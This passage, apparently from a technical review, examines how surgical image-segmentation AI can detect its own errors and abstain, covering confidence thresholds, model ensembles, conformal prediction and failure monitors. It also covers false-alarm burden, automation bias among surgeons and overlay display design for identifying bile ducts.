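They then left each organ out of training in turn, so that every label the classifier gave that organ had to be wrong. On colour images, the classifier had low confidence in 36% of patches from the unfamiliar organ, compared with 40% of patches from familiar ones. It therefore confidently mislabelled nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar patches. With a camera that recorded eight bands of light, these low-confidence rates improved to 42% for unfamiliar patches and 23% for familiar ones, but the classifier still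 confidently mislabelled more than half of the unfamiliar patches.

A confidence threshold can withhold a label when the model scores a tube at 55% cystic duct and 43% common bile duct, but it can't catch a confident error, because high-confidence labels pass. Designers can still choose a better quantity to threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared ten rules for withholding answers. A rule based on uncertainty about the critical classes scored 0.285 on a measure of missed critical cases, where lower is better, against 0.436 for a general measure of uncertainty. Its overall error score was only slightly worse than that of entropy (0.143 against 0.127).

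### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can train several models on the same task and have the system withhold a label when the models disagree. This can catch a confident error that only one model makes. If chance differences in training led one model to label a tube as the cystic duct with 98% confidence, the others may well label it as something else.

In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three copies of a brain-tumour model from different random starting points, then tested them on deliberately damaged scans from 271 patients whose scans were not used to train any of them. Under the strongest uneven brightness, a single model's uncertainty rose by only about 5%, although its calibration error rose by about 25%. Disagreement among the three copies rose by 23%, and by 31% under the strongest blur. This disagreement was better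 at detecting damaged scans than at locating errors, since its ability to identify mislabelled voxels fell slightly as the damage increased.

*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tested five models that label organs, bones and vessels on CT and MRI, and compared signals for detecting badly outlined structures. It rated each signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Disagreement among the five models scored 0.92 to 0.94, while the entropy of a single model's predictions scored 0.60 to 0.83. Reviewing the most uncertain fifth of the structures would have found 75 to 81% of the failures.

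But the two versions of the system had missed 75 and 88 structures entirely. These structures had no outlines to score, so reviewing outlines by uncertainty could not have found them.

*Lost in the Folds* (2026) found that sets of models trained on the same data from different random starts detected failures better than sets trained on different portions of the data. *IMPACT-Seg* used different portions, so its results may understate how well disagreement between models can detect failures.

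A method called dropout, which needs less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Wong and colleagues ran theirs 20 times for each patient. The resulting entropy ranked wrong voxels above correct ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.975 for the weaker of their two models. In the enhancing tumour, however, that model's entropy stayed near zero whether a patient's outline was good or badly wrong, so any sensible threshold would have accepted every outline.

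The most serious limit is that models can agree and be wrong. If five models each mislabel 10% of difficult tubes, and their errors are independent, all five will mislabel the same tube only once in 100,000. But the errors are not independent if adhesions hide the cystic duct and the common bile duct seems to enter the gallbladder, because all five models receive the same misleading image. The models may also all lack the same class, such as the aberrant duct, or share the habits of the surgeons who labelled their training images.

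Combining signals can also weaken the method. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* multiplies uncertainty by 1 minus confidence to decide which pixels to refer to a person. It reports that this makes referral more efficient, but the formula is poorly suited to confident errors. The system would refer a pixel with an uncertainty of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.55 (a score of 0.18) before one with an uncertainty of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.98 (a score of 0.016).

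### Detecting unfamiliar images

The software can also check whether a frame resembles the training images. It measures how far the frame's values in one of the network's later layers are from those of the training frames, and withholds its labels if the distance is unusually large. This check doesn't use the model's confidence, so it can catch confident errors caused by smoke, blood or a new camera.

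A check for unfamiliar images is much less likely to catch a common bile duct mistaken for the cystic duct in a clear image, because the training set contains many similar frames. An aberrant duct may also go undetected, since most of the image is ordinary liver and fat.

A detector that rejects unfamiliar images will also withhold many correct labels, because a model can still label some of those images correctly. In the study by Shet and colleagues, the strongest uneven brightness lowered the average overlap score only from 0.900 to 0.882, so a detector that rejected every damaged scan would have discarded mostly good outlines.

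### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the model's actual record on held-out cases, so it works even if the stated probabilities are wrong. For a system that confirms the critical view of safety, and a target of wrongly confirming at most 10% of incomplete views, it goes like this:

1. Engineers collect 99 incomplete views that they did not use in training.
2. The model scores each one for completeness.
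3. The engineers sort the scores and take the 90th from the bottom as the threshold.
4. In use, the system confirms a view only if its score is above the threshold.

The score for a new incomplete view from the same mix of cases is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in order among the 99 existing scores. Only ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false confirmation is 10%. If the model is overconfident, the 99 scores are high, so the threshold is high too.

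The method therefore protects against confident errors common enough to appear in the held-out cases, but does little against rare ones, because the 10% is an average. That is why the standard threshold in Xiang and colleagues' study failed so often on disputed videos.

Their remedy was a single threshold that had to pass a separate statistical test for each of several groups, including all incomplete views, the disputed ones, views that the system confirmed too early, and incomplete views from particular countries and equipment makers. They aimed for 90% assurance that every group's error rate was at most 10%. With the stricter threshold, the system wrongly confirmed two of the 39 disputed views in the test videos instead of eight, and seven of all 238 incomplete views instead of 25. However, it also confirmed only 10% of complete views on time, down from 35%.

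Even then, seven of the system's 15 confirmations were wrong, about the same share as under the standard threshold (25 of 54). Conformal prediction limited the share of incomplete views that the system confirmed, but a surgeon who sees "complete" needs to know how often that message is wrong. Only 62 of the 300 test videos had a complete view, so a small share of the incomplete ones made up about half of the confirmations. With *p* at 7/15, the cost rule would allow a confirmation only if a wrong one were barely worse than a needless "not yet". The researchers also tried to limit the share of wrong confirmations directly, but couldn't certify a limit of even 30%.

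Stricter limits require a larger number of difficult cases. To certify a limit for a group with 90% assurance, engineers need at least 22 held-out cases from that group if the limit is 10%, and at least 230 if it is 1%. The SAGES training set has 135 disputed videos, which is too few to certify a limit of 1%.

Engineers can use the same idea to add a safety margin to an outline. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, widen the predicted mask by an amount learned from held-out images, which would suit a duct or a No-Go zone. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shrinks the mask to limit the share of wrongly included pixels, which would suit a Go zone. These margins allow for misplaced edges, but they don't correct the label if the model has mistaken the common bile duct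 for the cystic duct. They also can't be applied to a structure the model missed, because it has no outline.

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same mix as the held-out ones. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that this assumption is less likely to hold at an outside hospital. A hospital should therefore recheck the threshold on its own operations before relying on it.

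### A separate monitor

A monitor is a second program that watches the first one's output and estimates whether it has failed. TCSR-Monitor, the one that *Beyond Uncertainty* proposes, works without access to the inside of the segmentation model. For each frame it calculates 22 features from the image, the model's probabilities and the recent masks:

| Group | Features | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
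| Confidence (7) | Mean probability inside the mask; highest probability; mean entropy; highest entropy; share of very uncertain pixels; mean distance from 50%; share of the frame marked | 57.9% |
| Shape (6) | Area; number of pieces; boundary length relative to the frame; total perimeter; elongation and solidity of the largest piece | 16.5% |
| Change over time (5) | Overlap with the previous mask; shift of its centre; change in area; mean and variability of the overlap across five frames | 5.0% |
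| Image quality (4) | Brightness; sharpness; contrast; glare | 20.6% |

A set of decision trees combines these features into one risk score. Computing the features takes about half a millisecond per frame, so speed is not an obstacle.

The researchers used ten recordings of robotic surgery from the public EndoVis 2017 collection. They used seven for training and setting thresholds, and the other three, with 825 frames in total, for testing. They damaged the test frames in six ways (blur, motion blur, noise, compression, brightness changes, and contrast changes) at five strengths each, which gave 24,750 damaged frames. They counted a frame as a failure if the mask overlapped the reference too little.

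To evaluate the monitor on unfamiliar kinds of damage, the researchers trained it on five kinds and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each kind. Its AUROC was 0.814, only slightly below the 0.827 it scored when trained on all six. Entropy scored 0.481, no better than guessing.

However, this comparison overstates how much the extra features help. A monitor trained on the confidence features alone did only modestly worse than the full one, so much of the advantage over entropy came from learning to combine several measures of confidence.

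A monitor could also score well just by detecting that an image is damaged. When the researchers used only damaged frames, the monitor still separated failures from good masks with an AUROC of 0.946, but at each single strength of damage the AUROC was between 0.807 and 0.861. The pooled result is higher because the segmentation model fails more often on badly damaged frames, so detecting severe damage helps predict failure. The lower figures are a better guide to how well the monitor separates wrong masks from right ones under the same conditions.

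On undamaged video, its AUROC was 0.877 for the worst failures, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.99. The interval is wide because the test frames came from only three operations.

The alarm threshold raised a harder problem. The researchers aimed to miss no more than 10% of failures, first with one threshold for all frames and then with a separate threshold for each strength of damage:

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
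|---|---|---|
| Failures missed, all damaged frames | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Failures missed, mildest damage | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| False alarms, all damaged frames | 17.6% | 34.2% |
| False alarms, mildest damage | 12.8% | 58.7% |

The single threshold met its target by catching about 95% of the failures in the most damaged frames but only half of those in the least damaged. Setting a separate threshold for each level of damage corrected this, but the monitor then raised false alarms on more than half of the correctly segmented frames at the mildest level. Using separate thresholds also requires knowing how badly each frame is damaged. The researchers knew because they had caused the damage, but software in an operating room would have to estimate it.

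In one test, plain entropy detected failures better than the monitor did. The researchers applied the monitor, without retraining it, to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model that they gave a box around each instrument. SAM2 failed on 51.2% of frames by the stricter definition, compared with 6.9% for the original model. Entropy detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.988 and the monitor with 0.930. By the looser definition, the figures were 0.984 and 0.896. SAM2 was usually uncertain when it failed, so entropy alone was enough. Developers need to compare entropy and the monitor on the model they plan to use.

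TCSR-Monitor has so far been tested only on a model that outlines instruments, so its value for anatomy is untested. An attempt to check it on gallbladder videos, again for instruments, failed because a coding error had left almost all of the reference masks empty. There is good reason to doubt that the instrument results would carry over to anatomy. If a model accurately outlines the common bile duct but labels it "cystic duct", all 22 of the monitor's features could look normal, because the mask is tube-shaped and steady, the picture is sharp and the confidence is high.

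The nearest equivalents for anatomy solve easier or different problems. Xiang and colleagues' threshold applies to a whole view and doesn't identify individual ducts, and *IMPACT-Seg* works on scans. In radiotherapy, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* describes a separate check on organ outlines, with an uncertainty threshold for each organ based on the share of faulty outlines the clinic wants to catch. Radiotherapy staff can correct an outline before treatment starts. None of these studies measured how often a monitor catches a confident mix-up between the cystic duct and the common bile duct.

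### The false-alarm burden

Researchers usually give false alarms as a share of frames, which makes them sound rarer than they are. The number per minute is 60*fr*/*L*, where *f* is the number of frames per second, *r* is the share of frames with a false alarm, and *L* is the average number of consecutive frames in each alarm. At 25 frames a second:

| Frames with a false alarm | Flagged frames per minute | Separate alarms per minute, if each lasts 10 frames |
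|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 12.8% | 192 | 19 |
| 58.7% | 880 | 88 |

The last two rows use TCSR-Monitor's rates at the mildest damage and assume that the damage lasts the whole minute. But even the rate in the first row would mean 60 false alarms in a 40-minute dissection. At that rate, if the system made one dangerous error in 1.5% of operations and the monitor caught every one, the surgeon would get about 4,000 false alarms for each real one, and ignoring an alarm would nearly always be right.

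Doctors already use software that draws boxes around possible polyps during colonoscopy. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* found false boxes on 1.2 to 5.6% of frames, depending on the product and setting. At 25 frames a second, that would be 18 to 84 falsely flagged frames a minute.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how researchers define one. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* reports averages of 0.07 to 0.2 per examination in some studies and 26 to 27 in others, even when the videos came from the same trial. More than 90% of false boxes lasted under half a second, so researchers who ignore brief ones count hardly any. A hospital comparing two products should first check the frame rate and minimum duration used for each count.

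Showing an alert only when a detection appears in several consecutive frames removes many false alarms but can also remove real ones. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes an analysis by Brand and colleagues of 111 full-length videos, with an average of 101 false alarms per examination. Requiring six consecutive frames cut that average by about 86%, to roughly 15. But when the requirement went above three frames, the system began to miss polyps, especially flat ones. A surgical monitor would face the same trade-off if a duct were recognisable only briefly between two camera movements.

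A single brief false alarm may do little harm. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* cites a study in which doctors dismissed over 95% of false alarms without delay, and the rest added less than ten seconds to the examination. But their effect may build up. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 examinations in Montreal. With the software on, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%.

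So the benefit of the software had disappeared by the fourth patient. The groups may have differed in other ways, but ordinary tiredness should have lowered the rate in the group without the software too. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, with about 3,000 patients, provides similar evidence. Both systems found every polyp when tested on their own, but only the one with the lower false-alarm rate (0.6%) helped doctors find more.

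This complicates the cost rule, which gives every false alarm a weight of 1. The hundredth false alarm of the day does more harm than the first, because it makes the surgeon less likely to act on a real one. A monitor with a very strict limit may therefore protect patients less well than a looser one whose alarms surgeons still act on.

### Why a blank screen doesn't mean "safe"

If the system removes a doubtful label and shows nothing in its place, the surgeon can't tell that it has abstained. The tissue looks like any other unmarked tissue, and it would look the same if the software had crashed. The missing label may well be over inflamed or scarred tissue, since the system is most likely to abstain where the image is hardest to read.

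The system should have a distinct sign for "not judged", such as grey hatching over the area with a short reason ("smoke" or "models disagree"). Designers also have to decide how much to withhold. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* notes that withholding single pixels produces fragmented maps, while withholding the whole image discards good labels along with bad ones. On an overlay, holes in the outline of a duct could look like safe gaps. Withholding the label for the entire duct avoids this and keeps the labels on other structures, such as the liver.

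A crash needs different treatment because software that has stopped can't draw a warning, and its last outline may stay frozen on the screen while the tissue moves underneath. A separate program can clear the overlay when new results stop arriving, and the display can show a small "labels live" light that stays on only while they keep arriving.

Labels should disappear quickly and return slowly, so that the display doesn't flicker between a name and a warning. The slow return makes the false-alarm rate matter even more. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of frames at random, and each flag removes the labels for three seconds. At 25 frames a second, the labels would be visible only when none of the last 75 frames had been flagged, which would be true 47% of the time. If the same number of false alarms came in clusters, the labels would be visible more of the time.

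Sometimes the system can ask for help. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* recommends a query when a small intervention is likely to settle the question, and handing the case to the clinician otherwise. In surgery, the query might be a request to clean the lens or hold the camera still. If fat still covers the duct, looking at the same image again won't help, and the system should report that it can't identify the structure.

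A more specific message can also be incomplete. When Xiang and colleagues' system did not confirm a view, it could list the conditions the surgeon had not yet met. It listed all of them in only 15% of the disputed videos, so a surgeon who corrected only the listed conditions would usually have left others unmet.

Abstention also can't help when the model misses a structure completely, because there is no label to withhold. Surgeons should therefore treat all unmarked tissue as unchecked, whether or not the system has displayed a warning.

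## How surgeons respond to wrong labels, and what the display should show

Any monitor will miss some wrong labels, which will then appear on the screen. The surgeon may reject such a label or follow it even though the tissue looks like something else. Psychologists call the second response automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, which SAGES published as a white paper, treats it as a risk that would remain even if the code were faultless. Surgeons under pressure rely on mental shortcuts, such as accepting the system's recommendations without examining them closely.

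### How often surgeons accept a wrong label

*The surgeon in the loop* (Morais, Filicori and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on automation bias in robotic surgery. Nineteen surgeons judged 20 still frames with mock AI overlays. They accepted 60.6% of the incorrect suggestions (43 of 71) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

The two rates are close together, which means that the surgeons were not very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose a system displays 1,000 suggestions, 50 of which are wrong, and surgeons respond as they did in the experiment:

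| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 950 correct suggestions | 731 | 219 |
| 50 wrong suggestions | 30 | 20 |

Of the 1,000 suggestions on the screen, about 50 (5%) were wrong. Surgeons accepted 761 suggestions, of which about 30 (4%) were wrong. Their judgement would have filtered out only about 20 of the errors, along with 219 correct labels. At these rates, leaving the final decision to the surgeon is a weak safeguard, though hospitals and manufacturers often point to it.

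If a system showed a false safe label in 1.5% of operations and surgeons followed 60.6% of those labels, rather than the 10% assumed earlier, they would take a wrong action in 0.9% of operations. That is several times the usual rate of major bile duct injury.

With 71 wrong suggestions, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate is about 48 to 72%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each surgeon gave several of the answers. A surgeon can also accept a wrong label without being misled by it, if they would have made the same mistake without help. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers have to compare each answer with what the surgeon would have said without it.

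The figure could be lower in live surgery. A surgeon looking at a still frame has only the tissue's appearance to go on, like the model. During an operation, the surgeon can also pull the gallbladder sideways, look at the duct from behind, wait for a ureter to contract or ask a colleague. The surgeon may also take more care because a mistake could harm a patient.

There are at least as many reasons to expect a higher figure. An experiment has to include many wrong labels to measure how people respond to them, whereas a surgeon using a good system might see only correct ones for several weeks and stop checking. The surgeon is also busy with the instruments and may be tired. In the injuries that Way and colleagues studied, the surgeon already believed that the common bile duct was the cystic duct, and a matching label would have strengthened that belief. Perhaps the largest difference is that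 experimenters ask people to judge each suggestion, while a surgeon who is operating can act on a label without ever deciding to trust it.

### Experience gives only partial protection

The best-known evidence on how experience affects people's responses to wrong AI suggestions comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested readers of different experience with an AI that suggested a score on the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, and they deliberately made some suggestions wrong. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

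Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The experiment involved scoring whole images rather than identifying a duct, so the percentages don't carry over to surgery. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that senior surgeons will catch the software's errors.

The same review describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A general warning at the start of an operation may therefore change very little. Training may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Cosma and colleagues recommend showing surgeons examples of both false detections and missed structures during training. This might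 work better than general AI literacy training because it is more specific. A surgeon who has seen the system label a common bile duct as the cystic duct knows to look for that mistake.

Surgeons can also be misled by written advice from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw expert reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable, so they had first erred towards acceptance about three times as often as towards rejection. The surgeons had accepted reasoning because it was plausible. Some of the models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are probably at least as plausible.

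An overlay can also distract experienced surgeons. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch videos of real injuries with or without Eureka's overlays. For one video, recognition of the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the 95% interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Surgeons without Japan's certificate of skill in keyhole surgery did better with the overlay, but among certified surgeons, 70.4% recognised the injury with it, compared with 84.6% without it.

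That difference among certified surgeons could easily be chance. The study suggests that colours may interfere with an expert's established way of searching the picture, but calls this explanation speculative. The overlay did not increase the number of times surgeons reported an injury that wasn't there. This does not prove the overlay is safe, because a surgeon in a real operation who suspects an injury and stops to look has done the right thing even if there is none.

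### What surgeons gain from labels

Two studies of gallbladder surgery found that overlays improved surgeons' answers. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Keio University in Tokyo. It colours an "alert zone", the tissue around the main bile duct that lies below a line drawn from Rouvière's sulcus to the base of segment 4 of the liver and the junction of the gallbladder with the cystic duct. It also colours the surface of the gallbladder, which surgeons should follow as they dissect.

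Ten trainees, who had each done between 34 and 110 gallbladder removals, watched ten-second clips from ten operations. They were split into two groups, and each group saw five operations with the overlay that the other group saw without it. After each clip, the trainees judged whether a proposed place to start cutting was safe. They were right 58% of the time without the overlay and 90% with it. On questions about the outline of the gallbladder surface, their score rose from 70% to 92%.

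The study gives the unaided score for the alert zone as 58% in its results and 64% in its discussion, so the gain was either 32 or 26 percentage points. Both are large for 50 answers in each condition.

A bigger doubt is whether the questions tested more than the ability to read the overlay. The overlay marked the zone in which the guideline says not to cut, and the questions asked whether a point was safe to cut, so a trainee could answer many of them by checking whether the point lay inside the colour. The result shows that trainees can read the overlay and are willing to use it, but they would presumably have read a misplaced zone just as readily. The researchers also excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, for whom the zone would be hardest to draw.

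*Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, the 2023 study by Endo and colleagues, examined how overlays change a surgeon's existing opinion. Four beginners and four experts watched 20-second clips from 20 operations at other hospitals, all taken just before the first cut into the membrane over the hepatocystic triangle. They drew where they thought the main bile duct and cystic duct ran. They then watched the clip again with the AI's markings and could correct their drawings.

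They changed 43 of the 160 drawings (26.9%). Four outside surgeons judged that 30 of the changes (70%) made the drawings safer. One change made a drawing less safe, when a beginner shifted the edge of the main bile duct slightly away from the gallbladder. The outside surgeons judged that the remaining 12 would not affect the first cut. Most of these altered the drawn width of the duct or how far it extended towards the bowel.

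One dangerous change in 160 is reassuring, but the researchers counted a change as safer if it moved the estimated position of the main bile duct towards the gallbladder. Their reason was that a surgeon who thinks the duct is nearer will start cutting further from it. An AI that always drew the duct too close to the gallbladder would therefore produce only changes that counted as safer. The study also had no group that watched the clip twice without the overlay, so some of the corrections may have come from a second look.

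The study provides little evidence about cases where the common bile duct is labelled "cystic duct" just before clipping. The AI marked the cystic duct poorly, with an overlap score of 0.208 out of 1, against 0.526 for the main duct, but the outside surgeons were judging the first cut, which depended little on where the cystic duct ran.

In pituitary surgery, the least experienced people gained the most from AI help. The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* summarises a 2024 test in which people outlined anatomy on still images with and without AI help. The help raised participants' average overlap with the reference from 70.7% to 77.5%, and medical students' overlap rose from 66.2% to 78.9%. The model alone had scored 79.1% on its test set. With AI help, the students nearly matched the model, as they would if they had mostly copied it.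 If so, they would copy its mistakes too.

### When the benefit outweighs the harm

Whether a display helps overall depends on how often the surgeon would have been wrong without it. Let *e* be the surgeon's error rate when working alone, *a* the error rate when the label is right, *b* the error rate when the label is wrong, and *w* the share of labels that are wrong. With the display, the surgeon makes an error in (1 − *w*)*a* + *wb* of cases. That is an improvement only if

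*w* < (*e* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

A rough estimate for the Keio trainees uses 42% for *e*, 10% for *a* and, borrowed from Morais and colleagues, 61% for *b*. The limit for *w* is then 63%. Because the trainees were wrong so often on their own, the display would reduce their errors even if more than half of its labels were wrong.

Suppose instead that surgeons misidentify the duct in 0.3% of operations, and that correct labels would reduce this to 0.1%. If they followed wrong labels at the same 61%, the limit for *w* would be 0.33%, or one operation in 300. A system that mislabelled the duct more often than that would cause more misidentifications than it prevented. The real *b* may be much lower for a surgeon who dissects carefully before clipping, but it would have to be very low to make up for a high error rate. A large benefit in a video quiz therefore doesn't show that the same display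 will help at the moment of clipping, when surgeons are nearly always right already.

Designers can improve these odds by making wrong labels easier to reject, but there is little direct evidence on how to do so. Cosma and colleagues reviewed 39 reports and found that researchers had only partly assessed distraction, automation bias and how often surgeons overrode the system. Most design choices rest on experiments from other fields or on reasoning about what each error would lead to.

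### Marking hazards only, or safe areas as well

If the model mistakes a duct for a safe area and the display colors it green, that encourages the surgeon to cut there. A display that marks only hazards would leave the duct unmarked after the same mistake, without encouraging a cut. That is a good reason not to mark safe areas. The display can still help with anatomy by naming structures. Surgeons surveyed in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) considered several AI functions highly useful, especially anatomical guidance.

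Even when a display marks only hazards, a missing mark can do harm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They were less likely to look at the cancer and spent less time looking at it. A surgeon who gets used to seeing ducts in red may likewise spend less time searching unmarked tissue.

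In October 2026 the New York Times reported on a Toronto system with a third category, a "yellow zone" that needs human judgement. Five of the 11 damaging contacts in Khalid and colleagues' study were in tissue that GoNoGoNet left unmarked. A yellow zone could at least mark such tissue as undecided.

In a difficult operation, most of the picture may be yellow, which gives the surgeon nothing to act on. Saying that yellow needs judgement can also suggest that green doesn't, although two of those 11 contacts were in the green. Yellow would be safer if the only other colour were red.

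The display's wording needs as much care as its colours. Cosma and colleagues advise against any "green-light" language that implies permission to divide tissue, and would present an alert as a prompt to reconsider the exposure, the traction or the critical view. An alert that reads "check what this tube joins" prompts the surgeon to gather evidence, while "cystic duct identified" suggests that no further checking is needed.

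Different systems use the same colour to mean different things. The Keio system paints its alert zone green and the gallbladder blue, while green on a Go/No-Go display marks tissue that is safe to dissect. A trainee who learned on a Go/No-Go display and moved to a hospital with the Keio system could mistake the alert zone for safe tissue. Until manufacturers agree on a standard, a hospital should check what each colour means on every system its surgeons have used, and label the colours in words on the screen.

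### Constant overlays or overlays on request

A constant overlay can alert the surgeon to a hazard they aren't thinking about. But it always covers part of the picture, and most of what it marks is irrelevant at any given moment. Cosma and colleagues suggest that a brief prompt at a decision point may be easier to interpret than a continuously coloured field, though a prompt that appears after a dangerous movement has begun comes too late to help.

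Constant assistance may also weaken the skill surgeons need to reject a wrong label. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods, so some other change between them may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a surgeon who has spent a year relying on software to colour the ducts may be slower to recognise one it misses.

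Showing labels only on request avoids much of this, but surgeons ask for help when they are in doubt. Most of the surgeons in Way and colleagues' study were not in doubt, so they would have had no reason to ask for labels.

A reasonable compromise is to keep labels off by default, let the surgeon call them up at any time, and have the system show them automatically at one or two fixed points, such as before the first clip. The surgeon should name the structure before the label appears. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment that measured automation bias as the effect of showing readers advice before they made their own decision. A reader who hasn't decided can adopt the advice without thinking independently. If the surgeon has said "cystic duct" and the display then shows "common bile duct", everyone in the room can see the disagreement.

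This order doesn't help when the surgeon and the model make the same mistake, and their agreement might then make the surgeon more confident. The team still has to check the anatomy before cutting, whatever the display shows.

### Showing uncertainty

The simplest visual cue is to draw doubtful labels more faintly. Endo and colleagues' system did this with a formula. The strength of the colour was 0.75 times the model's probability plus 0.25, where 1 is solid:

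| Model's probability | Strength of colour |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 |
| 55% | 0.66 |
| 98% | 0.99 |

Fading the less certain labels shows the model's confidence without making the surgeon read a number. It would distinguish a 55% label from a 98% one, which ordinary overlays show in the same way. But the fading is only as accurate as the probability behind it. If the model is 98% confident that a common bile duct is the cystic duct, the wrong label appears almost solid, and a surgeon who has learned to distrust faint colours will tend to trust it. All eight surgeons saw the same kind of fading, so the study can't show whether it helped.

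Faintness is also ambiguous, because the same colour looks stronger on pale fat than on dark liver, and smoke fades everything. A few distinct styles would be easier to read than a continuous scale. When the model can classify something as a duct but not determine which one, the display could keep the outline and change the text from "cystic duct" to "duct, not identified". This label is less precise but accurate, and it shows the surgeon that the duct still has to be identified.

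Another common proposal is to show an explanation with the label, usually a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the model. In the experiment described by AuntMinnieEurope, six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with AI advice, and then with advice and heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but believable. In the outlet's summary, AI can mislead radiologists "and make the error more persuasive".

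That could happen in surgery. If a model mislabels the common bile duct, a heatmap would probably still highlight that duct, because the label was based on that part of the image. The surgeon would see the right place highlighted and might take this as support for the label. A heatmap can reveal that a label depends on something irrelevant, such as glare on an instrument, but it can't show which of two similar ducts is in the image.

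### Separating what is visible from what is inferred

Some overlays outline tissue that the camera can see, and others show where the model predicts a hidden structure lies. Endo and colleagues' system did both. Rouvière's sulcus and the edge of the liver were usually visible, but the ducts lay under fat and membrane, so the system marked their likely course on the surface above. Experienced surgeons make the same kind of estimate. It is useful for choosing where to start, but surgeons shouldn't mistake it for a sighting of the duct.

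The Keio alert zone has an inferred edge too. One end of its upper border is the junction of the gallbladder and the cystic duct, which nobody can see before dissection. Annotators marking early frames for training placed this junction partly from how the anatomy looked after dissection. The model learned to draw a definite line through a point that is hidden when surgeons most need the line.

This distinction matters for the claim by Sahnan, the surgeon at St Mark's, that Eureka points out hidden structures. According to Hello Rayo, he also compared the change to giving up a printed street atlas for Google. Online maps are based on surveys of the streets they show, but nobody has surveyed the patient's ducts, so an overlay that draws one beneath fat is predicting its position from data on other patients.

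Cosma and colleagues recommend distinguishing confirmed visible structures from inferred regions. A designer could use a solid outline for visible tissue and a dashed one for a predicted course, and make the dashed line solid only after the surgeon has exposed the structure. Labelling the training data is the hard part, because if annotators draw visible and hidden stretches of a duct in the same way, the model has no basis for separating them. Developers need annotators to record which parts they could see in each frame and which they filled in.

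### A clean view at one touch

To reject a wrong label, the surgeon has to examine the tissue underneath it. A filled patch of colour can hide details that might show the label is wrong, such as the fine vessels on the surface of a duct or the slow contraction of a ureter. Thin outlines hide less. Cosma and colleagues propose letting the surgeon dismiss the overlay or ask for clean video at any time. The result for certified surgeons in the Eureka study is weak evidence, but it gives another reason to make both easy to do.

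Surgeons should be able to turn the labels off with one action and no menu. Surgeons have both hands on instruments, so a foot pedal or a button on the camera would suit them better than a touchscreen. The screen should then show that the labels are off, or someone who looks up a minute later may think the system has found nothing to mark.

Putting the overlay on a second monitor, as Anaut does with Eureka, keeps the main picture clean throughout. The surgeon can compare the two pictures and has to decide to consult the AI. But doing so means looking away from the instruments, and the surgeon may not look at the second monitor at all during a delicate step. Everyone else in the room can also see it, so the hospital has to consider how they will use it.

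### Who should see the screen

The London pituitary system displays its results on tablets positioned for the surgical residents and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon", according to the record of a trial at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery. Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations, carries the record. The pituitary gland lies beneath the optic nerves, and surgeons reach it with a camera passed through the nose. The system analyses the live video to identify anatomy, instruments and the stage of the operation. The aim is to help the residents and nurses follow the operation and anticipate the next step without the surgeon having to stop and explain.

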